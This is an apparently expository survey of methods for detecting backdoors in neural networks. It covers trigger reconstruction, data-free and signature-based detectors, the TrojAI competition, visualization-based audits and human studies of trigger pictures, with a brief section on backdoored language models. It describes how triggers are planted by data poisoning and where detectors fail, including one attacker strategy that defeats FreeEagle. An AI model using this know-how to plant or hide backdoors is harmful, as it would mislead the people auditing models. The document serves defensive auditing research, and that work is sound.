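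A trigger that works only on one source class takes a lot of computation to find because the auditor has to search every pair of classes. For 43 traffic signs, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor in a digit classifier, which has only 90 pairs, and left a fuller test to later work. Some attacks have no trigger. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) describe backdoors that make a network misclassify one or a few particular images, so there is no shared pattern to reconstruct.

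### Triggers that change with the image

Style triggers break the assumption in another way. Wood grain, for example, changes different pixels by different amounts in every image, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods miss such backdoors because they look only for static pixel patterns.

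Their method, FeatureRE, looks for the regularity inside the network instead. A small auxiliary network learns to alter each image differently, while a mask selects some of the activations in one of the classifier's layers. The search is for alterations that keep each image close to the original and give the selected activations nearly the same values across images, with those values leading to the target class. The idea is that a style trigger may look different in photographs of a dog and a bus but have a similar effect on the units that carry the backdoor.

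The auditor then gets a set of altered photographs instead of a single patch. If they all share a new grain or tint, a person may be able to describe the trigger. But the auxiliary network can produce any alteration that has the right effect on the activations, so the images may look nothing like the attacker's style. The Trojan Attack patterns have the same problem, and it is likely to be worse when the search has more freedom.

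### Recovery from one photograph

Neural Cleanse averages over many images partly to rule out changes that work on only one of them. SmoothInv, which Mingjie Sun and Zico Kolter introduced in 2023, needs only one clean photograph. Searching from one photograph on an ordinary network would usually produce faint adversarial noise, so SmoothInv adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, denoises them with a diffusion model and averages the network's outputs. Tiny patterns rarely survive this process, so the gradient favours larger, more visible changes. As the search raises the score for the target class, a pattern related to the planted trigger can appear without any mask or penalty on area.

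Sun and Kolter found that, in backdoored ImageNet classifiers, patterns recovered from one photograph also worked on nearly all other images. This check matters because a pattern that fools the network on the image it came from could be an ordinary adversarial example. However, the averaging could erase a faint trigger, as it could in ordinary feature visualisation.

DeBackdoor (2025) searches for triggers without the gradients from inside the network that SmoothInv and FeatureRE both need. It starts from families of possible triggers, such as patches or blended patterns, and tries different settings to find one that makes the network assign many clean images to the same class. The result is easy to describe because it belongs to a known family, but a trigger outside those families may go undetected.

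## Synthesised images read by a program

Neural Cleanse and TABOR produce an image of the suspected trigger, but they report a backdoor based on a numerical score. Some later detectors don't need a person to recognise anything in the images. A program synthesises images, or something like them, then either measures how the network responds or passes the results to a second network, which classifies the first as backdoored or clean. The program still needs a rule for telling a suspicious network from a normal one.

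### Starting from random noise

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; not the Neural Cleanse team) describes a detector that needs only the network's weights. Starting from an image, which can be random noise, it searches for a small change that strongly activates the second-to-last layer, without targeting a particular class. It then checks whether any class's score has risen unusually far. The idea is that training on a trigger creates a shortcut to the target class, which a search for high activation will tend to find.

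As in Neural Cleanse, x′ is an image x altered by a mask m and a pattern p. The program looks for

max over m, p and w of { Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x′) − λ|m| }

Here rᵢ is the activation of unit i in the second-to-last layer. The weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The program adjusts them during the search because the auditor doesn't know which units carry the backdoor. Suppose three units have activations of 2, 5 and 3. Equal weights give a weighted sum of 3.3, but putting all the weight on the second unit gives 5. The search therefore tends towards an ordinary visualisation of the unit that can be activated most strongly, with a penalty on the area of the change.

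The program repeats this for many starting images and calculates the average rise in each class's logit:

Lₖ = average over x of { fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x) }

The program flags the network if Lₖ reaches a threshold T for any class k. In one backdoored network, the target class's logit rose by at least 600 for each of ten starting images. In a clean network, no logit rose by more than 10. Wang and colleagues report that, with thresholds from 55 to 400, the program detected more than 85 per cent of backdoored networks and cleared more than 90 per cent of clean ones.

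The detector's AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.99 whether it started from photographs or noise. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, the test used only ten backdoored and ten clean networks, which make 100 backdoored-clean pairs.

The search also produced pictures in which the changes for backdoored networks often had the shape of the trigger, such as a cross, though sometimes in the wrong colour or place. For clean networks, the changes looked like noise. A person could use these pictures to investigate a flagged network, but the detector does not use them to flag it.

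Weaker backdoors were harder to find. When the team poisoned 0.7 per cent of the training data, the trigger worked on 65 per cent of images and the AUC was 0.91. With 0.5 per cent poisoned, those figures fell to 30 per cent and 0.70. A trigger this weak may still be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

The team's second detector needs a few clean photographs per class. It looks for a single change that moves all the photographs into a given class, and for separate changes that each do this for one photograph. If a backdoor is the easiest way to reach that class, both searches should find it and produce similar activations. The detector correctly classified 82 of 85 backdoored networks and 84 of 85 clean ones, compared with 48 and 54 for Neural Cleanse. It also did better on the backdoor that worked only 30 per cent of the time, with an AUC of 0.82.

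### Triggers the data-free detector misses

*FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the data-free detector on many more kinds of backdoor. For each kind, the paper used 30 per cent of its networks to choose a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 5 per cent of the clean ones, then measured how many backdoors the detector found in the rest. The table gives the percentage detected for triggers that work on any image and for those that work only on chosen source classes.

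| Network and images | Patch, any image | Photo filter, any image | Patch, chosen classes | Photo filter, chosen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 20 ImageNet classes | 76 | 90 | 18 | 38 |
| GoogLeNet, traffic signs | 23 | 31 | 19 | 28 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Seven-layer network, digits | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The detector worked fairly well on the ResNet-50 when the trigger affected every class. It found only 32 per cent of the backdoors there when the trigger was a faint overlay, and it found none of the backdoors that used a green meadow as the trigger in photographs of sheep.

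Triggers that work only on images from certain source classes undermine the assumption behind the search. To plant one, the attacker also adds the trigger to images from other classes and leaves their labels correct. The network learns to ignore the trigger in those images, which weakens the link between the trigger alone and the target class. Random noise contains nothing that resembles a source class, so a search that starts from noise may have no shortcut to find.

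On VGG-16 networks with the simplest kind of trigger, a patch that worked on any image, the detector flagged none of the backdoored networks but 2 per cent of the clean ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the search recovers better images from deeper networks. They paired each of these architectures with a different dataset, so the table can't separate the effect of depth from that of the data. But the original study recovered recognisable triggers from ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, which suggests that CIFAR-10 isn't the whole explanation for the VGG-16 result.

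### Searching from the middle of the network

Fu and colleagues built a detector, FreeEagle, that cuts the network at a middle layer and searches for activations there that make the later layers choose a given class. It doesn't make an image. An image search has to work back through the early layers, where triggers take many forms. By the middle layer, a patch and a photo filter may both appear as high values in a few units.

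FreeEagle makes such a list for each class and records the probabilities that the later layers give to all the other classes. If the lists for cats, trucks and frogs all give an unusually high probability to "ship", then "ship" may be a target class. For each class, the program averages the probabilities it receives from the other classes' lists. If v is the set of these averages and Q₁ and Q₃ are its lower and upper quartiles, the network's score is

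S = (max(v) − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

A clean CIFAR-10 network scored 0.96, and one with a patch backdoor scored 3.68. Another backdoored network scored only 0.40. Its average for "cat" was already high because cats and dogs resemble each other, and the backdoor raised a second class to a similar level, so no single class stood out. FreeEagle therefore measures the distance from a typical clean score, which Fu and colleagues set at 1 for colour images. By this measure, the three networks score 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60.

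Across all networks and attacks, FreeEagle detected 65 per cent of backdoors, compared with 11 per cent for the older detector. It found between 70 and 89 per cent of the patch, overlay and filter backdoors that worked only on chosen classes, and 62 per cent of those triggered by the meadow. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but the gap is large and appears on all four kinds of network in the table.

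FreeEagle's improvement came from not synthesising an image. It can flag a suspicious target class, but the auditor has no image to compare with the training data and must look for the trigger by other means.

An attacker can also try to defeat FreeEagle by confining the backdoor to the layers before the cut. On traffic signs, this reduced detection to 44 per cent, but the trigger then worked only about 5 per cent of the time.

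Both detectors are data-free, meaning they need no photographs to examine a network, but they still need a threshold. Fu and colleagues chose theirs using networks they knew to be clean or backdoored. An auditor who receives one unfamiliar network has no such set of known networks, and a threshold from another task may not suit the one being examined.

### TRIGS: a signature made from class images

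*TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024) describes a program that synthesises images from many clean and backdoored networks and uses them to train a second network to tell the two groups apart, so nobody has to decide in advance what a trace of a trigger looks like.

For each class, the program makes one image to maximise the class's logit and another to minimise it. Both searches start from a random image and run for 200 steps, with penalties on large pixel values and total variation. A network with ten classes therefore gives 20 images, which together form its signature.

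The signature becomes unwieldy when there are many classes. An ImageNet classifier produces 2,000 images with three colour values per pixel, or 6,000 values at each position. TRIGS can replace these with 11 statistics, such as the mean, the median and the counts in four ranges of values. It calculates them separately for the images that raise the logits, for those that lower them and for the whole set, which leaves 33 values per position, whatever the number of classes. A convolutional network, ResNeXt-50, then uses these values to classify the suspect network as clean or backdoored.

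Hussein and colleagues used three collections of networks to train and test the detector. The first had 1,000 VGG networks for training and 200 for testing, all trained on CIFAR-10. The second had 2,000 small ResNets for training and 200 for testing, all trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They made the third themselves from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 networks for training and 200 for testing. Half the networks in each group had backdoors. In the first two collections, the test networks had different triggers from the training networks, so the detector couldn't succeed by memorising triggers.

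The table gives the AUC, followed by the percentage of networks classified correctly.

| Images in the signature | CIFAR-10, VGG | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising each logit | 0.60, 57% | 0.93, 83% | 0.73, 66% |
| Lowering each logit | 0.96, 92% | 0.96, 92% | 0.82, 75% |
| Both | 0.95, 90% | 0.98, 93% | 0.94, 87% |
| Statistics of both | 0.99, 96% | 1.00, 99% | 0.84, 76% |

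Ordinary class images, which raise the logit, did worst in every collection and were little better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Images that lower the logit did much better, and those from a backdoored CIFAR-10 network had visible marks in the corners, where the attacker had placed the trigger.

Hussein and colleagues suggest that this is because the trigger moves any image towards the target class, so adding it may be the easiest way to lower the score of every other class. In a network with ten classes, adding the trigger would therefore help nine of the searches. When the program raises the logits instead, the trigger helps only the search for the target class, and that search may find ordinary features of the class first, like the goose's plumage in the earlier example. An auditor who looks only at conventional class images may therefore see only the less informative half of the set.

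TRIGS was also much better than earlier methods on the vision transformer. One of these, MM-BD, looks for a class whose logit can exceed the others by an unusually large margin. Its AUC was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on Tiny ImageNet, but 0.59 on the transformer. The researchers also ran the developers' code for Universal Litmus Patterns, which learns test images to expose backdoors, but couldn't come close to the published results. Scores reported by a detector's own developers therefore need independent confirmation.

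### An auditor without example networks

TRIGS can make a signature without photographs, but it can classify that signature only after training on networks labelled as clean or backdoored. An auditor without such networks has to get them from someone else or train them. Training them requires some data for the task, enough computing power for hundreds of networks, and a guess about what kind of trigger the attacker used.

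Hussein and colleagues tested how little data and how few example networks an auditor could use. They gave the attacker half of the Tiny ImageNet training data and the auditor a separate 4 to 10 per cent. With 1,000 example networks of the same architecture as the suspect, 6 per cent of the data was enough for excellent results. When the auditor trained small ResNets and the attacker used VGG-16, the AUC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9. If the auditor had at least 8 per cent of the data, 250 example networks were enough, but performance could drop with only 100.

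Training 250 networks is practical for a small classifier but could take a great deal of compute for a large one. The example networks in this test also resembled the suspect networks, since both had small patch triggers that made the network assign images of every class to one target class. The study doesn't show that a detector trained on patch triggers would recognise a photo filter used as a trigger, or a trigger that works on only one class. If an auditor trains the detector on the wrong type of trigger, it could give a confident but worthless result.

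A detector's warnings are also less reliable when few networks have backdoors. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 networks from a public library, ten of which have backdoors, with a detector that correctly classifies 87 per cent of clean networks and 87 per cent of backdoored ones. It will flag about nine of the ten backdoored networks, but also about 129 clean ones. Only about 6 per cent of the flagged networks will have a backdoor, so the auditor still needs a way to examine each of them more closely.

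### The TrojAI programme

The widest test of automated detectors came from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began work in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of competitive rounds run with NIST. The organisers produced 19,264 networks for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The rounds covered image classification first, then other tasks such as language, object detection and malware analysis.

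The image-classification rounds used artificial scenes. In the early rounds, the organisers pasted an object, such as a traffic sign, onto a background, such as a street photograph. A typical trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background. Other triggers were filters that changed the colours of the whole picture.

A network could contain up to four triggers, and many worked only under certain conditions. One might affect a single source class, while another might need to be red or to appear at the bottom left of the sign. The organisers also put triggers on correctly labelled images that didn't meet the conditions, so that the network had to learn the conditions as well as the shape.

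NIST divided each round's networks into three sets. It published the training set, kept the test set for scoring entries, and held back a third set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the test set. The table covers the five rounds on detecting backdoors in image classifiers.

| Round | Published for training | Hidden test | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
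| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |

The organisers deliberately reduced the number of training networks over time. In some later rounds on other tasks, they released only one clean network and one backdoored one, to test whether a general detector could adapt to a new task from so few examples. These rounds are closer to the situation of an auditor who can't train hundreds of example networks.

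Teams submitted finished software, and NIST ran it on the hidden networks without an internet connection and returned the scores. Researchers could study the published networks and their images while designing a detector, but nobody could look at a trigger recovered from a hidden network before the software gave its answer. Reese and colleagues explain that human inspection was out of scope because the programme was aimed at automated tools. The competition therefore provides no evidence on whether a person would have improved the verdicts.

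### How the detectors fared

At first, the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean network a 90 per cent chance of having a backdoor, the penalty is −log 0.1, or 2.3. At 99.9 per cent the penalty is 6.9, although an auditor would flag the network either way. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. The organisers later switched to the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The AUC is fairer for comparing detectors, but an auditor can't tell from a good AUC which scores should count as suspicious.

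The two main approaches the teams developed were trigger reconstruction (which the programme calls trigger inversion) and weight analysis. Weight analysis calculates statistics of a network's weights, such as their averages and the singular values of each layer, without running any images through the network. It trains a classifier on these statistics from networks known to be clean or backdoored, so it needs labelled examples, as TRIGS does.

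Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small networks. One team's version reached an AUC of 0.99 in both a malware round and a reinforcement-learning round, but only 0.75 in object detection, the visual task among its reported results. Its cross-entropy there was 0.64, barely better than the 0.69 from predicting 50 per cent every time. With the data and trigger type held fixed, its accuracy tended to fall as networks grew, perhaps because a larger network can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes to the weights.

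Reese and colleagues judge trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the networks became larger, though it took far more computation. It is the closer of the two approaches to feature visualisation, so searching for inputs proved useful even when no person examined the results.

The networks' origin affected the comparison. The organisers trained most of the early image classifiers from scratch with different random starting weights, which suited trigger reconstruction. Networks adapted from one common starting point suit weight analysis, because the detector can look for unusual changes from the original weights. All the vision transformers in the TRIGS study came from one pre-trained network. TRIGS doesn't inspect weights directly, but its results on these transformers may still be better than an auditor should expect on networks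 of unrelated origin.

Detectors didn't carry over easily to new kinds of network. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them even when the basic idea stayed the same. Within image classification, TRIGS had a smaller drop in performance when the architectures were mismatched.

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some detectors responded to a network's ordinary errors, and others to adversarial patches that worked even though nobody had planted them. The organisers tried to reduce these false alarms by making the networks accurate and more resistant to adversarial examples, but they couldn't eliminate them. They also found "natural Trojans", which a network can learn from clean data, for instance by associating cows with grass. These are much like the natural backdoors in the TABOR study.

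Reese and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible but not simple, and that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the network's normal performance. Repairs can weaken a backdoor, but a defender can't be certain that it is gone. They advise organisations to test models before using them in critical systems, and also to check where the data and models came from, filter inputs and monitor the models after deployment.

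## Can the pictures tell 24 altered networks from normal ones?

TRIGS needs hundreds of example networks, about half of them with backdoors, before it can classify a new one. An auditor who has only clean networks could more simply make the same pictures from them and from the suspect network, then check whether the suspect's look different. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this on 24 deliberately altered networks and 12 normal ones. They call such a test "counterauditing", since it involves planting faults to check whether an audit finds them.

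### The altered networks

All 36 networks are ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet. The 12 normal ones differ only in their random seed, which determines, for example, the starting weights.

Ten of the altered networks have what Denain and Steinhardt call stark anomalies. Most of them make noticeably more mistakes on ordinary photographs than a normal network, so a plain accuracy test would catch them. Three learned from images with random noise added, and none got more than 40 per cent of ordinary test images right. One learned from images with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, and it got 60 per cent right. The other six went through adversarial training, which makes a network harder to attack by training it on images altered to fool it.

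The remaining 14 networks have subtler alterations:

- Six have a backdoor with a pixel pattern as the trigger. Their accuracy on clean images fell by one percentage point at most, but on images with the trigger it is close to zero.
- Four learned a spurious cue. The researchers wrote the number of the correct class in the bottom right corner of 10, 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the training images.
- Three never saw one of the classes during training. The missing classes are the backpack, the academic gown and the Welsh springer spaniel.
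- One learned from a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. This hardly affects its overall accuracy, but it does badly on a few classes such as the harmonica, because the blur hides the instrument.

### What a caricature exaggerates

Denain and Steinhardt used caricatures as their only kind of feature visualisation. A caricature is feature inversion applied to a single photograph. If h(x) is the list of a layer's activations for the photograph x, the program looks for

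caricature(x) = arg max over x′ of { h(x′) · h(x) }

with the usual penalties and random movements. Suppose a photograph of a fox gives three units activations of 4, 1 and 0. A picture that gives them 8, 2 and 0 scores 8 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 34. A picture that gives them 5, 5 and 9 scores only 25, because the third unit counts for nothing. The program therefore exaggerates whatever the layer already detects in the fox.

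The program works from clean photographs, as an activation atlas does, so nothing in them would lead it to draw a trigger. Its pictures can reveal the backdoor only indirectly, if the poisoned training has also changed how the network represents foxes.

An earlier version of the method, in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), starts the search from the photograph itself. The paper shows caricatures of a red fox made at different depths of a network called VGG-M. The earliest layers only strengthened the colours, later ones brought out long lines and then round shapes, and the last convolutional layers brought out the fox's head. The deepest layers produced a mixture of fox heads, several of them in the background. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also exaggerates chosen features in real photographs, but it warns that a realistic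 picture isn't necessarily a good explanation. To expose a spurious feature, the picture may have to differ from the photograph more than the method's penalty allows.

For comparison, Denain and Steinhardt also tested four attribution methods, each of which explains the network's own top answer:

- Guided backpropagation uses the gradient of the class logit for each pixel, but discards negative values on the way back through the layers.
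- Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the photograph.
- Grad-CAM combines the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients, and marks large regions.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

### The anomaly score

A program compared the pictures using LPIPS, a measure of visual distance. LPIPS passes two pictures through a separate network, in this case AlexNet, and measures how much the resulting activations differ. Earlier research had found that LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of similarity.

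If z is the suspect's picture for one photograph, and z₁ to z₁₂ are the normal networks' pictures for the same photograph, the anomaly score is

A = (average of d(z, zᵢ) over the 12 normal networks) / (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over their 66 pairs)

where d is the visual distance. If the suspect's picture is on average 0.32 from the normal ones, and those are on average 0.20 from one another, the score is 0.32 / 0.20 = 1.6. The division matters because some photographs produce quite different pictures from one seed to the next. If the normal pictures were 0.30 apart, the same suspect would score only 1.07.

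The researchers averaged this score over 50 ImageNet photographs that were not chosen to contain a trigger. For caricatures, they also averaged over seven layers from different parts of the network, so each network's score came from 350 caricatures. A method counted as detecting an altered network if the network's average score was higher than the scores of all 12 normal networks.

This rule would wrongly flag nearly 8 per cent of normal networks, because a thirteenth normal network, scored on the same terms as the other 12, would have a 1 in 13 chance of scoring highest. The study set aside no extra normal networks to check this.

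### What each method detected

The table gives the number of networks that each method detected. Guided Grad-CAM had the same results as Grad-CAM.

| Alteration | Networks | Caricatures | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
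| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 17 | 15 | 15 | 13 |

Caricatures detected more altered networks than any attribution method, and they were the only method to flag all six backdoored networks. The backdoor result is unlikely to be luck. If backdoors had no effect on the scores, there would be a 1 in 18,564 chance of all six backdoored networks scoring higher than all 12 normal ones.

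No single layer did as well as the average. Individually, the seven layers flagged 3, 4, 5, 3, 0, 5 and 0 of the six backdoored networks. Averaging helps because a normal network may look odd at one layer but not at the others. Suppose a backdoored network scores 1.04 at each of two layers, while one normal network scores 1.06 and 0.96 and another scores 0.95 and 1.05. At each layer, one of the normal networks scores higher than the backdoored network, so neither layer alone flags the backdoored one. But the backdoored network has the highest average, at 1.04 compared with 1.01 and 1.00.

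An auditor who had picked one layer in advance could therefore have missed every backdoor. The combined result depended less on the choice of visual distance. When the researchers replaced AlexNet with VGG or SqueezeNet, caricatures from all the layers together still flagged at least five of the six.

The score responds to any unusual training, good or bad. Caricatures flagged all six adversarially trained networks, although a supplier might use adversarial training to make a network safer. A high score gives an auditor a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the network has a backdoor or was trained to resist attacks.

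On the other subtle alterations, caricatures detected one network in eight, about what chance would produce. Integrated gradients showed almost the opposite pattern, flagging all four networks with a spurious cue but only one with a backdoor. An auditor using only one method would miss a kind of fault that the other finds easily.

No method detected the networks with a missing class. Denain and Steinhardt had expected the missing spaniel class to be the hardest to detect, because ImageNet has many other dog classes, but the methods also missed the backpack and the gown. A random sample of 50 photographs from 1,000 classes will usually contain no example of a given class, and the alteration may make little difference to the other pictures.

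### Which images set off the fault

The second task was to pick out the inputs on which an altered network behaves unusually, such as images with the trigger. This time the researchers supplied both normal images and images affected by the alteration. They gave each image an anomaly score and checked whether the affected images scored higher.

They measured success with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the same measure as the AUC in the TRIGS tests, but written as a percentage and applied to images. It is the chance that a random affected image scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose three triggered images score 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9, and three clean ones score 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8. The triggered image scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 78%.

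The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC for each group of altered networks.

| Pictures | Backdoor | Spurious cue | Missing class | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 100 | 69–80 | 43–69 | 87 |
| Integrated gradients | 94–99 | 42–85 | 46–61 | 85 |
| Grad-CAM | 95–99 | 53–55 | 58–81 | 76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 96–100 | 51–70 | 40–74 | 79 |
| Caricatures, six earlier layers | 37–80 | 39–77 | 32–67 | 28–82 |
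| Caricatures, last layer tested | 69–93 | 51–64 | 46–51 | 73 |

For backdoors, the attribution methods were almost perfect, while most layers' caricatures were close to chance. The last layer's caricatures did much better, although they had flagged none of the six backdoored networks in the detection test. This makes sense if the backdoor has little effect on late activations until the trigger appears. The suspect's late layers may then respond as if to the target class, while the normal networks still respond to the object in the photograph.

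The test was easy for attribution maps because they explain each network's top answer. A backdoored network misclassifies nearly every triggered image, while the trigger doesn't affect the normal networks. An auditor with the same images and the same 12 normal networks could probably have found the backdoored ones just by comparing answers.

Attribution maps have done worse in other tests. In 2020, Lin and colleagues found that most of the seven attribution methods they tested failed to locate more sophisticated triggers. In a later test by Casper and colleagues, most methods located the trigger approximately but did no better than a simple baseline.

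Results for the network trained on blurred faces depended heavily on the images used. No method detected it from the 50 random photographs, but all four attribution methods reached an AUROC of at least 76 when given affected images. The network's pictures differed from those of normal networks, but too few of the random photographs revealed the difference.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to tell sheep from cows, with a red patch as a planted shortcut. The network often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM marked the sheep in one of these photographs but couldn't reveal the patch, because the photograph didn't contain it. The researchers found the patch only by working out which training images had most influenced the answer and which pixels in them were responsible, which an auditor can't do without the training data.

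### Why the researchers call the test easy

Denain and Steinhardt consider their tests easy compared with a real audit, partly because the normal networks are nearly identical. Clean networks collected from several sources would produce pictures that differ more from one another, which would increase the denominator and lower the suspect's score. An auditor who could train 12 clean copies with the same architecture, data and settings would have little need for the suspect network, since any of the copies could replace it.

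Another reason is that three of the six backdoored networks were trained on heavily poisoned data. Heavy poisoning is more likely to affect how a network represents ordinary photographs, which is all the test can detect. Backdoors planted with very few altered images, like those of Casper and colleagues, might leave much weaker traces. But caricatures also flagged the other three backdoored networks, so heavy poisoning can't fully explain the caricatures' success.

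Picking out affected images was easy because the researchers supplied images with the trigger, which a real auditor would not normally have.

The failures are more informative than the successes because the conditions were so favourable. If a method can't detect a missing class with 12 near-perfect copies for comparison, it is unlikely to do better with worse copies.

### A measurement instead of a reader

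A network could count as detected without anyone recognising anything in its pictures. Denain and Steinhardt looked at some of the pictures, and their impressions agreed with the scores. The caricatures from networks trained with noise looked nothing like the normal ones, while those from a network with a spurious cue in 30 per cent of its training images looked almost the same as normal. Denain and Steinhardt didn't test whether other people could tell altered networks from normal ones by looking at the pictures.

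A person might well do worse than the program, which can average small differences over 350 caricatures. People also have expectations about what a good picture looks like. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives this as a reason to score attribution maps by computer, since a user who expected a different map may reject one that correctly marks a shortcut.

However, a person might notice the same odd shape in ten pictures even if it barely changed the visual distance, and could then search for it in photographs. The anomaly score doesn't show what shape to search for. The public archive for *Auditing Visualizations* contains the weights of all 36 networks, the pictures and the scores, so other researchers could run the missing test with human readers.

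### Later comparisons

Some methods look for anomalies without using any normal networks. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes a defence that makes explanation heatmaps from the suspect network alone. It assumes that the heatmaps for a backdoored class look alike whatever the photograph shows, and it looks for an unusual class with the MAD test, as Neural Cleanse does. Another method, SpRAy, groups the heatmaps of many images and looks for unusual groups. It revealed, for example, that a classifier was using photographers' watermarks to recognise horses. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that a person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a fault or a legitimate way of recognising the class.

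*BackdoorBench* (2024), a collection of backdoor attacks and defences, includes feature visualisation and Grad-CAM among its 18 analysis tools. It would be well suited to repeating the experiment with more varied triggers.

Comparing a suspect model with a reference model has since become an active area of research on language models, where it is called model diffing. Developers often fine-tune a public model, which means training it further, so the auditor can compare the suspect with the exact model it came from. This original is a closer match than a network trained from another seed.

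*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies this to backdoors. The researchers ran the same prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose average activation differed most between the two. All the prompts contained the trigger, an advantage the attribution maps also had.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) is closer in design to the experiment by Denain and Steinhardt. It runs several methods on the same backdoored language models, all made from Qwen3.5-4B, and uses the same clean model as the reference throughout. Each method produces a ranked list of words and is scored by how high it ranks the backdoor's target word. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" at the top. This score measures whether the method identifies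 the hidden behaviour, whereas the anomaly score measures only whether something has changed.

Even with the original model available, differences can be hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as an open challenge to tell which features of a fine-tuned model come from the fine-tuning.

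## Planted backdoors put to 1,000 people and a public competition

The study of 24 altered networks did not establish whether a person could look at a picture and name a trigger. Casper and colleagues tested this in 2023 by planting backdoors in a network, with triggers that anyone could describe, such as a fork or a smiley face. They used nine methods to make pictures of the triggers and asked 1,000 people what the pictures resembled. Because they had chosen the triggers, they knew which answers were right. They then opened the same network to outside teams in a competition that ended in March 2024.

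### Twelve backdoors in one ResNet-50

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes over ImageNet, with a small share of the images altered or relabelled. They chose the target classes at random. The training planted the twelve backdoors in the table and four more that the researchers kept secret, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Wrong answer | Attack success |
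|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | any image | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | any image | albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | wallets | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | red wolves | goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | any image | vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | any image | ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | piggy banks | ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | ladles | capuchin monkey | 82.0% |
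| Fork | Natural object | any image | cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | any image | bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | any image | cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural object | any image | spoonbill | 42.8% |

Each patch covered about 8 per cent of the image. The researchers varied its colours, added noise and blurred its edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to respond to any sharp edge. They poisoned one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style. For each natural object, a separate detector found photographs that already contained it, and the researchers changed the labels on about one image in 1,500.

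The natural-object backdoors work much less often than the others, but Casper and colleagues suggest they may be the most realistic. A backdoored network learns to link forks with cicadas much as an ordinary network learns to link forks with food.

### Nine ways to picture a trigger

Each method made 100 pictures per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on its own objective. They gave every method the target class. For triggers that work on only one kind of image, they also gave the source class to the five methods that aren't feature visualisation. An auditor would not know either class.

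| Method | How it makes a picture | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | searches for a small mask and pattern | among the worst |
| Fourier, inner units | visualises ten units linked to the target class | among the worst |
| Fourier, target class | visualises the class logit | among the worst |
| CPPN, inner units | visualises ten units linked to the target class | worse than the target class |
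| CPPN, target class | visualises the class logit | among the best |
| Adversarial patch | adjusts the pixels of a patch directly | in between |
| Feature-level patch | adjusts activations inside BigGAN | among the best |
| Feature-level patch, retrained generator | trains BigGAN to produce many different patches | among the best |
| SNAFUE | finds natural images that act like synthetic patches | among the best |

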